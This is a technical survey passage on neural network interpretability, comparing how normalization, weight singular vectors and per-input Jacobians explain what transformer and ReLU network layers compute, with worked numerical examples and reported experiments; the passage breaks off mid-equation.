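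The same reasoning applies to matrices that write to the residual stream, such as W_out. Every later layer reads the stream through a LayerNorm, so whatever W_out writes along the all-ones direction has no effect. Subtracting the mean from each column of W_out removes that component. Once the analyst has centred every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, the stream has mean zero and LayerNorm's mean subtraction does nothing. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that LayerNorm and RMSNorm are then the same operation, division by the standard deviation. Models trained with RMSNorm need only the gain step. Centring their weights would change what they compute, because RMSNorm does not discard the mean.

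Stolfo and colleagues also centre the unembedding matrix over the vocabulary by subtracting its average row from every row. The average row adds the same number to every token's score, so it doesn't affect the probabilities, but it can dominate the matrix's SVD.

Folding is exact at every input and takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to take the SVD of an unfolded matrix that is applied to a normalized vector. The factor (1/r)(I − yyᵀ/d) remains in the Jacobian after folding.

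In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) fold the gain and mean subtraction of the final normalization into the unembedding matrix, which gives each token t a fixed vector u_t. The token's score for a final stream vector h is then u_t · h divided by the scale of h, up to a constant. Folding doesn't remove this division, so they hold the scale fixed when deriving how a small push on the stream changes the scores. This omits a term that shrinks or stretches all the scores, before the constant is added, by the same percentage. Their vectors therefore describe well which tokens a push favours, but not how it changes the model's overall confidence.

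### Normalization after a layer

Some architectures normalize a layer's output instead of its input, or normalize both. The scale and the direction that normalization removes then depend on the layer's unnormalized output, z = Wx. If r is the root mean square of z, the Jacobian is (1/r)(I − zzᵀ/‖z‖²)W, and W affects all three factors.

For W = diag(2, 4) and x = (1, 1), applying RMSNorm before W gives a single nonzero gain of 3.16, with its output along (1, −2). Applying RMSNorm after W gives a gain of 0.8, with its output along (2, −1). If every entry of W were ten times larger, the first gain would be 31.6 but the second would still be 0.8, because the normalization cancels any overall scaling of W. When RMSNorm follows a matrix, the absolute size of the matrix's singular values therefore doesn't indicate how strongly the layer contributes. That depends largely on the normalization's learned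 gain, which can't simply be folded back into W because RMSNorm computes r before applying the gain.

*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) compares these placements in a simplified transformer without MLP layers. It splits each token's vector into a length and a direction, and treats normalization as a factor that sets how fast the direction turns from layer to layer. The analysis reproduces a known problem with Post-LN, which normalizes the stream after each update, where token vectors collapse toward one another in deep layers. The paper favours Peri-LN, which normalizes both the input and the output of a layer and makes good use of both early and deep layers.

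Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, work out how a normalization after each update limits the Jacobian spectrum. Their networks apply one attention layer over and over, adding η times its output (plus a fixed input) to the current state and then applying RMSNorm. If every token vector entering the normalization has length at least R, and γ_max is the largest entry of the gain in absolute value, then the largest singular value of one step's Jacobian is at most

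(γ_max/R)(1 + η‖J_att‖),

where ‖J_att‖ is the largest singular value of the attention layer's own Jacobian. (Their RMSNorm scales vectors to length 1. With the definition used above, R would be a root mean square.) Large weights raise the bracket, but they often lengthen the vectors too, and so raise R.

Normalization can cancel the growth produced by a fixed matrix, as a rotation in two dimensions shows. Suppose each step adds to the state x a copy of x rotated by 90°. Without normalization, every vector grows by a factor of √2 per step, so a small difference between two states grows 32-fold in ten steps. If RMSNorm rescales the state to unit length after each step, it divides a unit-length state's update by √2. Small differences perpendicular to the state then have a gain of 1, and those along it have a gain of 0. Both singular values of the fixed matrix are √2, which would wrongly suggest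 that differences keep growing in the normalized system.

Tomihari and Karakida also trained such networks to solve Sudoku puzzles. They measured the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth of a small perturbation per step, which is zero when perturbations neither grow nor shrink. In networks with normalization the exponents concentrated around zero, and only those networks reached high accuracy. The largest exponent in the successful networks was about 0.1. The exponents were similar on an image dataset and a language-modelling task. A training penalty that pushed the largest singular value of each weight matrix toward 1 improved accuracy, so weight spectra still had a measurable role.

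The link between near-zero exponents and accuracy is a correlation across hyperparameter settings. These networks also had no MLP layers and no masking of later tokens. The bound is loose. When combined with an existing estimate for attention, it grows with the number of tokens, whereas the largest singular value measured in untrained layers stayed roughly constant.

### Neurons that act through the scale

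Every token's score contains the same factor 1/r, so a layer can change all the scores even if the unembedding matrix maps its output to zero. Suppose a model has a three-dimensional stream and two tokens, whose scores are the first two coordinates after RMSNorm. For the stream vector (2, 1, 0), the scores are 1.55 and 0.77, and the first token gets a probability of 68%. If a neuron adds 4 to the third coordinate, r rises from 1.29 to 2.65, the scores fall to 0.76 and 0.38, and the first token's probability drops to 59%. The unembedding matrix maps the neuron's output to zero, so the third axis comes last in that matrix's SVD.

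Stolfo and colleagues found neurons of this kind, known as entropy neurons, in the last MLP layer of several language models. (Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.) They started with neurons in GPT-2 Small whose weights give them a large output vector but a nearly uniform effect on the token scores. This combination is odd because weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, should shrink a neuron that does nothing. They used the SVD of the unembedding matrix to find where the output goes. The matrix's singular values drop almost to zero at around the 755th of 768, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the directions beyond that point.

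"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" tested whether neurons affect a model's loss, its prediction error, through the final LayerNorm. It replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, first with the LayerNorm scale free to change and then with the scale held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases fixing the scale removed all but a small fraction of the effect. The scale accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. The mechanism is thus common, but its importance varies for unclear reasons. One possible reason is dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes activations. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models,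 the one trained with dropout had smaller singular values at the bottom of its unembedding spectrum.

These neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. The strongest one in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The model becomes very sure of the next token in passages that repeat earlier text. In those passages, keeping this neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

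This is a counterexample to discarding the smallest singular values. The bottom dozen directions of the unembedding matrix have almost no direct effect on the scores, yet the model uses them to regulate its confidence. The weights helped the researchers find the neurons, but only because they knew that a normalization followed and asked what purpose a large output in such a direction could serve.

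The effect shows up in the Jacobian only at some inputs. In the three-dimensional example, the derivative of both scores with respect to the third coordinate is zero at (2, 1, 0), because a small step perpendicular to a vector does not change its length to first order. At (2, 1, 4) the derivatives are −0.14 and −0.07. The Jacobian reflects a change of scale only to the extent that the stream already has a component in the direction of the step. To see the full effect of switching the neuron on, we have to make the finite change and rerun the model.

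### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

Folding could remove normalization entirely if the model worked without the input-dependent scale. Heimersheim tried to achieve this in GPT-2 Small by replacing each standard deviation with a constant, its average over a few texts. Earlier measurements had suggested that the standard deviation varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. Even so, replacing all the standard deviations at once broke the model irreparably. Replacing them with averages is a much stronger intervention than holding the scale at its value for one input, which leaves the output at that input unchanged.

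Heimersheim successfully removed the normalizations by fine-tuning the model while switching them off one at a time, beginning with those in front of the MLP layers and finishing with the one before the unembedding. The first position and the end-of-text tokens had their own constant until near the end. The procedure took about 500 million tokens of training text, or two hours on one GPU. The best resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, against 2.966 for a model with LayerNorm after equivalent fine-tuning. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. He roughly estimates that a difference of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

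Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger models needed an extra training penalty that keeps the standard deviation similar across token positions. On a version of the Pile without tokens absent from OpenWebText, the loss was higher than in the best model with LayerNorm by these amounts:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Gap to the best |
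|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

For GPT-2 Large, nearly all of the gap comes from the fine-tuning itself, since the control model that kept LayerNorm got worse by almost as much. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap between models with and without LayerNorm. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original, because it made extreme errors on a very small number of texts. Its median loss was close to the original's.

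Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling once training is over. Their results support a narrower claim, that a model in the GPT-2 family can learn to work without it, with slightly worse performance on average. Suddenly replacing LayerNorm broke the original GPT-2, so that model does rely on it. Fine-tuning also changed more than the normalization, since the unusually long vectors at the first position disappeared. Heimersheim leaves open whether findings about the modified model apply to the original. Neither study covers a model with SwiGLU layers.

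Removing LayerNorm also disabled the entropy neurons, which regulate the model's confidence. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing any of the top three at its average activation raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. The modified model was overconfident. The entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 (estimated from the reported confidence interval) to 0.034. The disappearance of the neurons' effect fits the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues proposed, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that other factors added to the overconfidence.

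Comparing the models also gives an estimate of the error from holding the scale fixed. Direct logit attribution, a standard method, multiplies a component's output by the folded unembedding matrix, with the scale frozen at its value for the input. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared this result with the actual change in the correct token's score when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream vector. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect. In the model without LayerNorm it was zero, because the final step is linear. Some of the 49% may be harmless, because changing the scale also shifts all the scores by a common amount, which cancels in the probabilities.

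Removing LayerNorm did not similarly help methods that rely on derivatives. Attribution patching uses the gradient at one input to predict the effect of replacing an internal vector with its value on another input. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, because the gradient through LayerNorm vanishes along the stream vector. On 480 prompts about which of two people receives an object, the predictions were no more accurate for GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm than for the fine-tuned model that kept it. Most of the error must therefore come from the remaining nonlinearities, which are the attention weights and the MLP activation functions.

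## The case for reading mechanisms from weight singular vectors

A trained network has a fixed set of weight matrices but an unlimited number of possible inputs, so some researchers look for what it has learned in the matrices themselves. They can decompose every matrix without collecting data or running the model, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's choice of texts or images. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) make this last point in *From Weights to Concepts* against activation-based methods, which inherit the biases of the dataset used to produce the activations.

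Millidge and Black (2022) compare the approach to static analysis of source code, which checks a program without running it. They suggest it could serve as a first check for harmful behaviour before anyone runs the model on live inputs. They accept that weights show the range of transformations a layer could apply, not the one it applies to a given input. Consistent with this, weight spectra set upper limits on the gain of plain MLP layers.

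### From singular vectors to lists of tokens

Millidge and Black worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks with 16 attention heads each. They take the SVD of a weight matrix and keep the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream space, which are the input directions for W_in and the output directions for W_out. They multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final state of the stream, to score every token in the vocabulary. Then they read the highest-scoring tokens and judge whether these have a theme. They also read the lowest-scoring tokens, because flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ unchanged, which makes the sign of each direction arbitrary. The projection also makes sense for input directions because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so a high score means that the token's embedding has a large component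 along the direction.

The clearest lists came from the value-output matrices of attention heads, which determine what a head copies from one token position to another. In one head of block 22, separate singular vectors covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another, fire and ice were at opposite ends of a single direction. Some heads gave only punctuation patterns or nothing recognizable. Random Gaussian matrices produced no readable lists, so the unembedding matrix does not produce a theme for every direction.

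The direction with the largest gain was usually one of the least informative, corresponding only to the most or least frequent tokens. Brown, who studied convolutional weights with Praggastis, also found the top direction systematically less interpretable. In one image classifier, that direction tended to encode a fur or hair texture common to many classes. A direction can have a large gain because it is needed for almost every input.

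For the MLP layers, Millidge and Black labelled the top 40 singular vectors of W_in in every block by hand, 960 directions in all. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme. The interpretable fraction rose with depth, and most directions in the first five or so blocks did not meet this threshold. They then had GPT-3 label the top 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2 and used a second prompt to check each label. The interpretable fraction typically rose from 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in late ones.

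When labeled by hand, the first singular vector was uninterpretable, the next ones were the most interpretable, and interpretability then declined. GPT-3 instead labeled about the same share of vectors as interpretable at every rank up to 30. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency and warn that GPT-3 tended to invent themes. The percentages are therefore rough, but both methods found more interpretable directions in later blocks.

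The SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, so subtracting one term deletes that direction. Millidge and Black removed the fire direction from its head and gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". The word's log-probability fell much more than when they removed other directions, and it rose when they removed a direction associated with ice. A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. They attribute this to similar processing in many layers.

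They concede that the method ignores LayerNorm and, being linear, can't find nonlinear representations. It was also much less successful with the query-key matrices, which determine where a head attends.

### Other parameters in the vocabulary's terms

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, apply the same projection to all of a transformer's weight matrices, without an SVD. They project each MLP neuron's input and output vectors separately. For an attention head with value-output matrix W_VO and an embedding matrix E, they compute EᵀW_VO E, a table of about 50,000 by 50,000 scores for how strongly each input token promotes each output token, and list the highest-scoring pairs. Among GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads, they pick out some that relate words by gender, geography or spelling.

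Individual neurons were harder to read. Dar and colleagues show examples of MLP neurons whose input and output vectors share at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, but only about 5% meet this standard. Millidge and Black report that most neurons don't give a coherent list of tokens, which was one of their reasons for turning to singular vectors.

A readable list does not show that the model uses the direction. Latent semantic analysis, an information retrieval technique, also finds readable themes by taking the SVD of a table of word counts by document, with no language model involved. To check their projections against the model's computation, Dar and colleagues ran GPT-2 Medium on 60 film reviews. At each layer, they counted how many of the top 100 tokens of the stream vector also appeared in the lists of the layer's most active parameter vectors. The overlap was higher than with a stream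 vector chosen at random from the same runs. The lists therefore reflect something about the computation, but the researchers needed inputs to identify the active vectors.

They also compared two BERT language models, trained from different random seeds, without using inputs. They matched each layer of one model to a layer of the other by correlating their projected weights, and most layers matched their counterparts at the same depth. Without the projection, the matching looked random. This is good evidence that the vocabulary gives separately trained models a common set of coordinates. They then used the projection to feed one model's internal vectors into the last layers of another, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Only 3 of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

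Dar and colleagues leave out LayerNorm and biases, arguing that normalization changes only the magnitude of an update, not its direction. This is true only after folding, and magnitude can matter too. For example, a token list would not show what the entropy neurons found by Stolfo and colleagues do, because these neurons act through the final LayerNorm's scale.

### Why attention heads suit the method better than MLP layers

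The output of an attention head at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_VO xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the normalized vector at position j and the attention weight Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to it. The attention weights depend on the input, but W_VO does not. If we hold the attention weights and the normalization scale fixed, the head is exactly linear, and its detached Jacobian from position j to position i is W_VO times a single number. The singular vectors of that matrix are the same at every input.

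Suppose the largest singular value of W_VO is 4, and two source tokens have components 1 and −1 along the corresponding input direction. If the head gives them 90% and 10% of its attention, it writes 4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.2 along the output direction. If it attends to them equally, it writes nothing there. Attention changes how much the head writes, but W_VO pairs the same input and output directions in both cases. The full Jacobian also includes terms for how the attention weights change with the input, which the SVD of W_VO leaves out.

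For attention heads, the SVD also avoids an ambiguity in how W_VO is split into parts. Dar and colleagues split it into "subheads" by pairing each column of the value matrix with a row of the output matrix. As in a deep linear network, rotating the space between these two matrices changes the subheads but not the SVD of the product.

In an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron's total pre-activation, which sums the contributions of all the singular components. A component of W_in therefore has no fixed output direction in the stream, because its effect depends on which neurons the other components have switched on. A linear map gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so a fire-ice axis works at both ends, but with ReLU one end can have no effect. The earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has leading direction (1, 1). The input (1, 1) gives pre-activations (3, 3),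 which ReLU leaves unchanged, while (−1, −1) gives (−3, −3), which ReLU sets to zero.

The case is stronger for the output side, because an MLP layer's output (before the bias) is always W_out times the neuron activations. The left singular vectors of W_out therefore describe the available output directions regardless of the gate values. The weights restrict the output directions of an attention head much more than those of an MLP layer. In GPT-2 Medium, a head's value-output matrix has rank at most 64 in a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, whereas the MLP matrices are nearly full rank.

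Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply the SVD to MLP layers. They treat each term in a projection matrix's SVD as a detector-effector unit, in which one singular vector detects an input pattern and scales a second vector that carries the output. They then estimate each unit's direct contribution to the model's predictions. In experiments on the GPT-2 family, their method identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activations. They also argue that using the original weights avoids such a network's approximation error.

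The decomposition is exact for each projection matrix, but a detector-effector pair from one matrix covers only half the layer. The effector of a W_in unit is a pattern over neurons before GELU. The contribution estimates therefore matter because they rank units by their effect on predictions, not just by gain. The GPT-2 models have plain MLP layers, while *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026) applies a variant of the SVD to Gemma-2-2B, a newer model with gated layers.

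### A data-free analysis of CLIP

Gentile and colleagues studied CLIP, which favours the method because it maps images and captions into a shared space, so one can compare a direction inside its image encoder with the embedding of any phrase. They folded the LayerNorm parameters into the adjacent matrices, then computed the SVD of each value-output matrix in the last 4 of the encoder's 24 layers. Each layer has 16 heads with 64 singular vectors per head, which gives 4,096 vectors in total.

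The method writes each output direction as a sum of a few concepts with positive coefficients, rather than listing the nearest phrases. An algorithm picks the concepts one at a time from a large dictionary. It scores each concept by how well it matches the part of the vector not yet explained, with a bonus for similarity to the concepts already chosen. The leading direction of one head was a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone" and other reds. In another head, it was a set of pairs, such as "two girls" and "two credit cards".

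The bonus is a compromise between coherence and reconstruction. Taking the nearest phrases gave coherent lists that captured little of the vector, while choosing concepts only for reconstruction captured more but made the lists less coherent. No method fully reconstructed every vector, even with 50 concepts. Still, when Gentile and colleagues replaced the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions, classification accuracy on four image datasets barely changed, so the parts that the concepts missed mattered little for these tasks.

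The researchers also edited the model. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats, and CLIP often relies on the background. The researchers used a language model to select the background-related singular vectors from the concept lists, then set the corresponding singular values to zero. The table gives percent accuracy overall and for the group of images on which the model did worst.

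| Edit | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random singular values removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, chosen from activations | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background singular vectors removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The random control shows that the labels pick out directions the model uses, which makes this much stronger evidence than a readable list. The gain over removing whole heads is modest, at 0.9 points overall and 2.6 in the worst group. Other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling singular values to suit a classification task added between 0.3 and 1.0 points on three datasets. Suppressing directions related to nudity and violence hardly helped CLIP return safe images for unsafe text queries (29.3% before and 29.5% after), whereas a model trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

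Gentile and colleagues note that a direction's contribution also depends on the attention weights and on how well the inputs line up with its input side. They leave MLP layers to future work. Their choice of late layers matters because few later computations can transform what these heads write before it reaches the output. This may partly explain why Millidge and Black also found more readable directions in later blocks.

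### When singular vectors are well defined and match features

If two singular values are equal, the SVD does not uniquely determine their singular vectors. The two terms add up to σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ), and rotating the u's and the v's by the same angle leaves this sum unchanged. If the values are merely close, a small change in the matrix can rotate the vectors by a large angle. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(2.01, 2) turns the leading direction by 32 degrees, while the same change to diag(4, 2) turns it by 0.3 degrees.

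Training noise could mix singular vectors whose singular values are close. In the heads that Millidge and Black examined, the singular values fell roughly exponentially up to the 64th, and no adjacent values were extremely close. But in a spectrum that falls 20-fold over 64 values, adjacent values differ by only about 5%, so individual vectors may still be unstable. The subspace spanned by a group of vectors with close singular values is more stable if a clear gap separates those values from the rest, so it is safer to interpret the group as a whole.

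An SVD also returns no more directions than the rank of the matrix, and they are always perpendicular. A model may represent many more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, and no SVD could then list them all. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ask when the singular vectors of query-key matrices should match a model's features, which are directions that each stand for one concept. A query-key matrix Ω gives a pair of vectors r and s the attention score rᵀΩs. This scoring rule is also the same for every input, up to the softmax that turns scores into attention weights.

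Their toy model learns feature directions and an attention head together, so both are visible. In one run, it stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its head had to attend whenever one particular feature appeared in the first vector and another in the second. After training, Ω had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along those two features. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to recognize 20 pairs of features with different strengths. All 40 features lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the strengths of the pairs.

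Several features can match perpendicular singular vectors only if the features are nearly perpendicular. In the toy model, they become nearly perpendicular during training because overlap between features makes the input harder to reconstruct. Franco and colleagues also prove that with a single relevant pair, the match is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they overlap little. If features align with singular vectors, only a few singular components should account for each attention score. Franco and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 and Pythia, where the true features are unknown, and the results were consistent with it. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) also treats singular directions as separate units of computation.

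These results explain how an SVD can find the right directions even though a model has more features than dimensions, provided each head uses only a few of those features. Franco and colleagues studied heads with fewer relevant features than dimensions. An MLP layer serves many more purposes than a single head, and Millidge and Black found that the MLP singular vectors covered a wider mixture of topics.

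### The neural feature ansatz

Token lists and edits concern individual directions. The neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed, is a more general reason to expect weight singular vectors to matter. (An ansatz is an assumed form that one justifies by its results.) It relates a layer's weights to the Jacobians of the whole network. Let J(xᵢ) be the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to the layer's input, for training example i. The average gradient outer product is

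G = (1/n) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ).

For any direction z, the number zᵀGz is the average squared effect of a small step along z on the output. As Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, point out, the leading eigenvectors of G are therefore the directions in which small changes to the input have the largest average effect. They state the ansatz for the first layer as

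WᵀW ∝ G^α for some α > 0.

*Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) states the ansatz for every layer, with gradients taken at that layer's activations. The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the right singular vectors of W, and raising G to a positive power changes neither its eigenvectors nor their order. If the ansatz holds exactly, the SVD of W therefore ranks input directions by their average effect on the network's output, and an analyst can read this ranking without data.

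Radhakrishnan and colleagues found empirical support for the relation between WᵀW and G in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and in transformers. Much of the literature uses a looser version of this relation. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) requires only that the correlation between the two matrices be close to 1, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) still describes them as highly correlated.

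Some of this correlation follows from the chain rule. Since the layer's pre-activations are Wx, G = WᵀKW, where K is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the pre-activations. If K were a multiple of the identity, the ansatz would hold with α = 1 for any W. *Feature learning as alignment* uses this decomposition to show that the ansatz amounts to alignment between the weights and K, and attributes the alignment to gradient descent.

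In deep linear networks, one can prove the ansatz. Suppose that neighbouring matrices are balanced, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. With two layers, J = W₂W₁ and

JᵀJ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

So W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of G. Tansley and colleagues extend this to L layers, where the exponent α is 1/L. A direction with gain 2 in the first of five layers then has gain 32 across the whole network. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps the weight matrices balanced if they start balanced. If they don't, weight decay brings them into balance exponentially fast.

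With activation functions, the ansatz can fail. Tansley and colleagues consider f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden neurons and no biases represents this function exactly with W = I, so WᵀW has no preferred direction. But the gradient is (1, 1) when both neurons are active and lies along an axis when only one is. Averaging the outer products gives

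G = ¼ × the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2),

which has eigenvalue 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1). No power of G is proportional to the identity. The network's output is on average most sensitive along (1, 1), and the SVD of W gives no hint of it.

The cosine similarity between WᵀW and G in this example is still 0.89. In one of Tansley and colleagues' experiments with five linear layers, the similarity between WᵀW and the fifth root of G was already 0.915 before training and 1.000 after. A high similarity alone is therefore weak evidence that the leading directions agree.

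Tansley and colleagues note that a wider network with added connections that do not affect the output can represent the same function and satisfy the ansatz. In the example, adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and output weight 0 is enough, because WᵀW then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Whether the ansatz holds therefore depends on how a network represents a function, not only on the function itself.

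*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) gives a stronger counterexample. It constructs a four-input problem in which WᵀW, at the weights that minimize the training loss, is nearly uncorrelated with any chosen positive power of G. The paper proposes a different relation between weights and data, derived from the conditions weights must satisfy at the end of training. The two counterexamples rule out the ansatz as a general law, but they don't show that trained language models violate it.

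Even when the ansatz holds exactly, it describes only an average. Suppose the whole network is the earlier ReLU layer with W_in = diag(3, 1) and W_out = I, and inputs are again spread equally over the four quadrants. Each neuron is active half the time, so G is half of WᵀW and the ansatz holds with α = 1. But throughout the quadrant containing (−1, 2), the first neuron is off and the output responds only to changes along the second axis, the direction with the smaller singular value.

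## The case for analysing the Jacobian at each input

The ReLU layer with W_in = diag(3, 1) has a leading weight direction that has no effect at the input (−1, 2). To explain what the layer does there, an analyst has to decompose the map it applies at that input. Researchers who take this view compute the Jacobian at each input of interest and take its SVD.

The Jacobian from a network's input to its output depends only on the function the network computes, so it stays the same under weight rescalings that preserve this function, even if they reorder a weight spectrum. The Jacobian also includes the effects of gates, normalization and later layers.

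### ReLU networks as collections of linear maps

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes describing a network by the regions of input space in which its gates stay the same. Each neuron in the first layer of a ReLU network splits the input space in two with a flat boundary. The neuron's weights set the orientation of the boundary, and its bias sets the distance from the origin. The boundaries cut the space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Within each polytope, the network applies one affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The diagonal ReLU layer above has four polytopes, the quadrants. Later layers add boundaries that bend where they cross earlier ones.

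*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proved that the inputs sharing an activation pattern form a convex polytope, by expressing the pattern as a list of linear inequalities that the input must satisfy. Black and colleagues label each polytope with a "spline code", a binary string that marks each neuron as active (1) or inactive (0).

Crossing a boundary usually switches one neuron. The other gates stay the same because the values inside the network change continuously, so the Jacobians on the two sides differ by a rank-one matrix. Black and colleagues conclude that polytopes with similar codes apply similar maps, unless some weights are unusually large. A network could therefore treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby polytopes.

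They tested this idea on the image classifier InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small. When they grouped GPT-2's hidden activations by spline code alone, many groups had a clear theme. One early-layer group collected "http" and "https", and a later one collected terms for groups of patients in medical trials. (GPT-2 uses GELU, so a code records which neurons are above threshold but does not fix a single linear map.) In InceptionV1, they counted the boundaries between the activations of two images and divided by the distance between those activations. This density was higher for pairs from different classes than for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network.

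Other results are evidence for directions that have the same meaning everywhere. In a standard factorization of GPT-2's activations, the directions mostly had a single theme across many groups of codes. Black and colleagues accept that some directions keep their meaning in all the polytopes of a layer.

They also expected that scaling a hidden vector up or down would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. The boundaries were densest in a shell about halfway between the vector and the origin, yet the class often changed far outside this shell, where boundaries are sparse. Biases could cause such changes without the vector crossing a boundary. For example, if the class scores in one region are α(1, 2) + (3, 0), where α is the scale of the input, the prediction changes from the first class at α = 1, where the scores are (4, 2), to the second at α = 4, where they are (7, 8).

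The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a direction may mean different things in different polytopes. Black and colleagues say they are not sure that the benefits of the approach outweigh these difficulties. They also leave open how to extend it to smooth activation functions and to attention, which multiplies together activations from different positions.

### Image denoisers without biases

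Within one polytope, a ReLU network's output is f(y) = J(y)y + b(y), where b(y) is the combined effect of all the biases. The SVD of J(y) describes only the first term. For example, the single neuron ReLU(2y + 1) outputs 3 at y = 1, with 2 coming from the Jacobian term and 1 from the bias.

In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues removed the second term by training networks with no additive constants. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number α leaves every gate unchanged, so f(αy) = αf(y), and J(y)y equals the output exactly. The change also made the networks more robust to noise levels outside the training range. A bias-free network trained on noise with standard deviations up to 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, still performed at state-of-the-art level when the standard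 deviation was 90, where its counterpart with biases did poorly. Researchers still build on this design, as in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026).

Each row of J(y) contains the weights the network applies to the noisy input pixels to compute one output pixel. Mohan and colleagues found that the weights in each row they examined summed to one. The rows averaged over uniform areas without blurring across edges, and over larger areas when the noise was stronger. In 40 by 40 pixel patches (1,600 dimensions), most singular values were close to zero. For the remaining singular values, the left and right singular vectors were nearly the same, so the network approximately projected the noisy image onto a small subspace. These vectors showed features of the clean image, while the vectors with near-zero singular values looked like noise.

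The size of this subspace explains how well the network removes noise. Mohan and colleagues measured it by the sum of the squared singular values, d, and found that d fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The clean image lay almost entirely inside the subspace, so the main error was the noise that remained there, about σ²d. This error is proportional to σ, so doubling σ should double the mean squared error, whereas with a fixed subspace the error would quadruple. The measured performance was consistent with doubling. The weight spectrum could not have shown this adaptation, because it is the same at every noise level.

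For denoisers, there is also a theoretical reason to decompose the Jacobian. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, show that the Jacobian of the best possible denoiser is

J(y) = Cov[x | y]/σ²,

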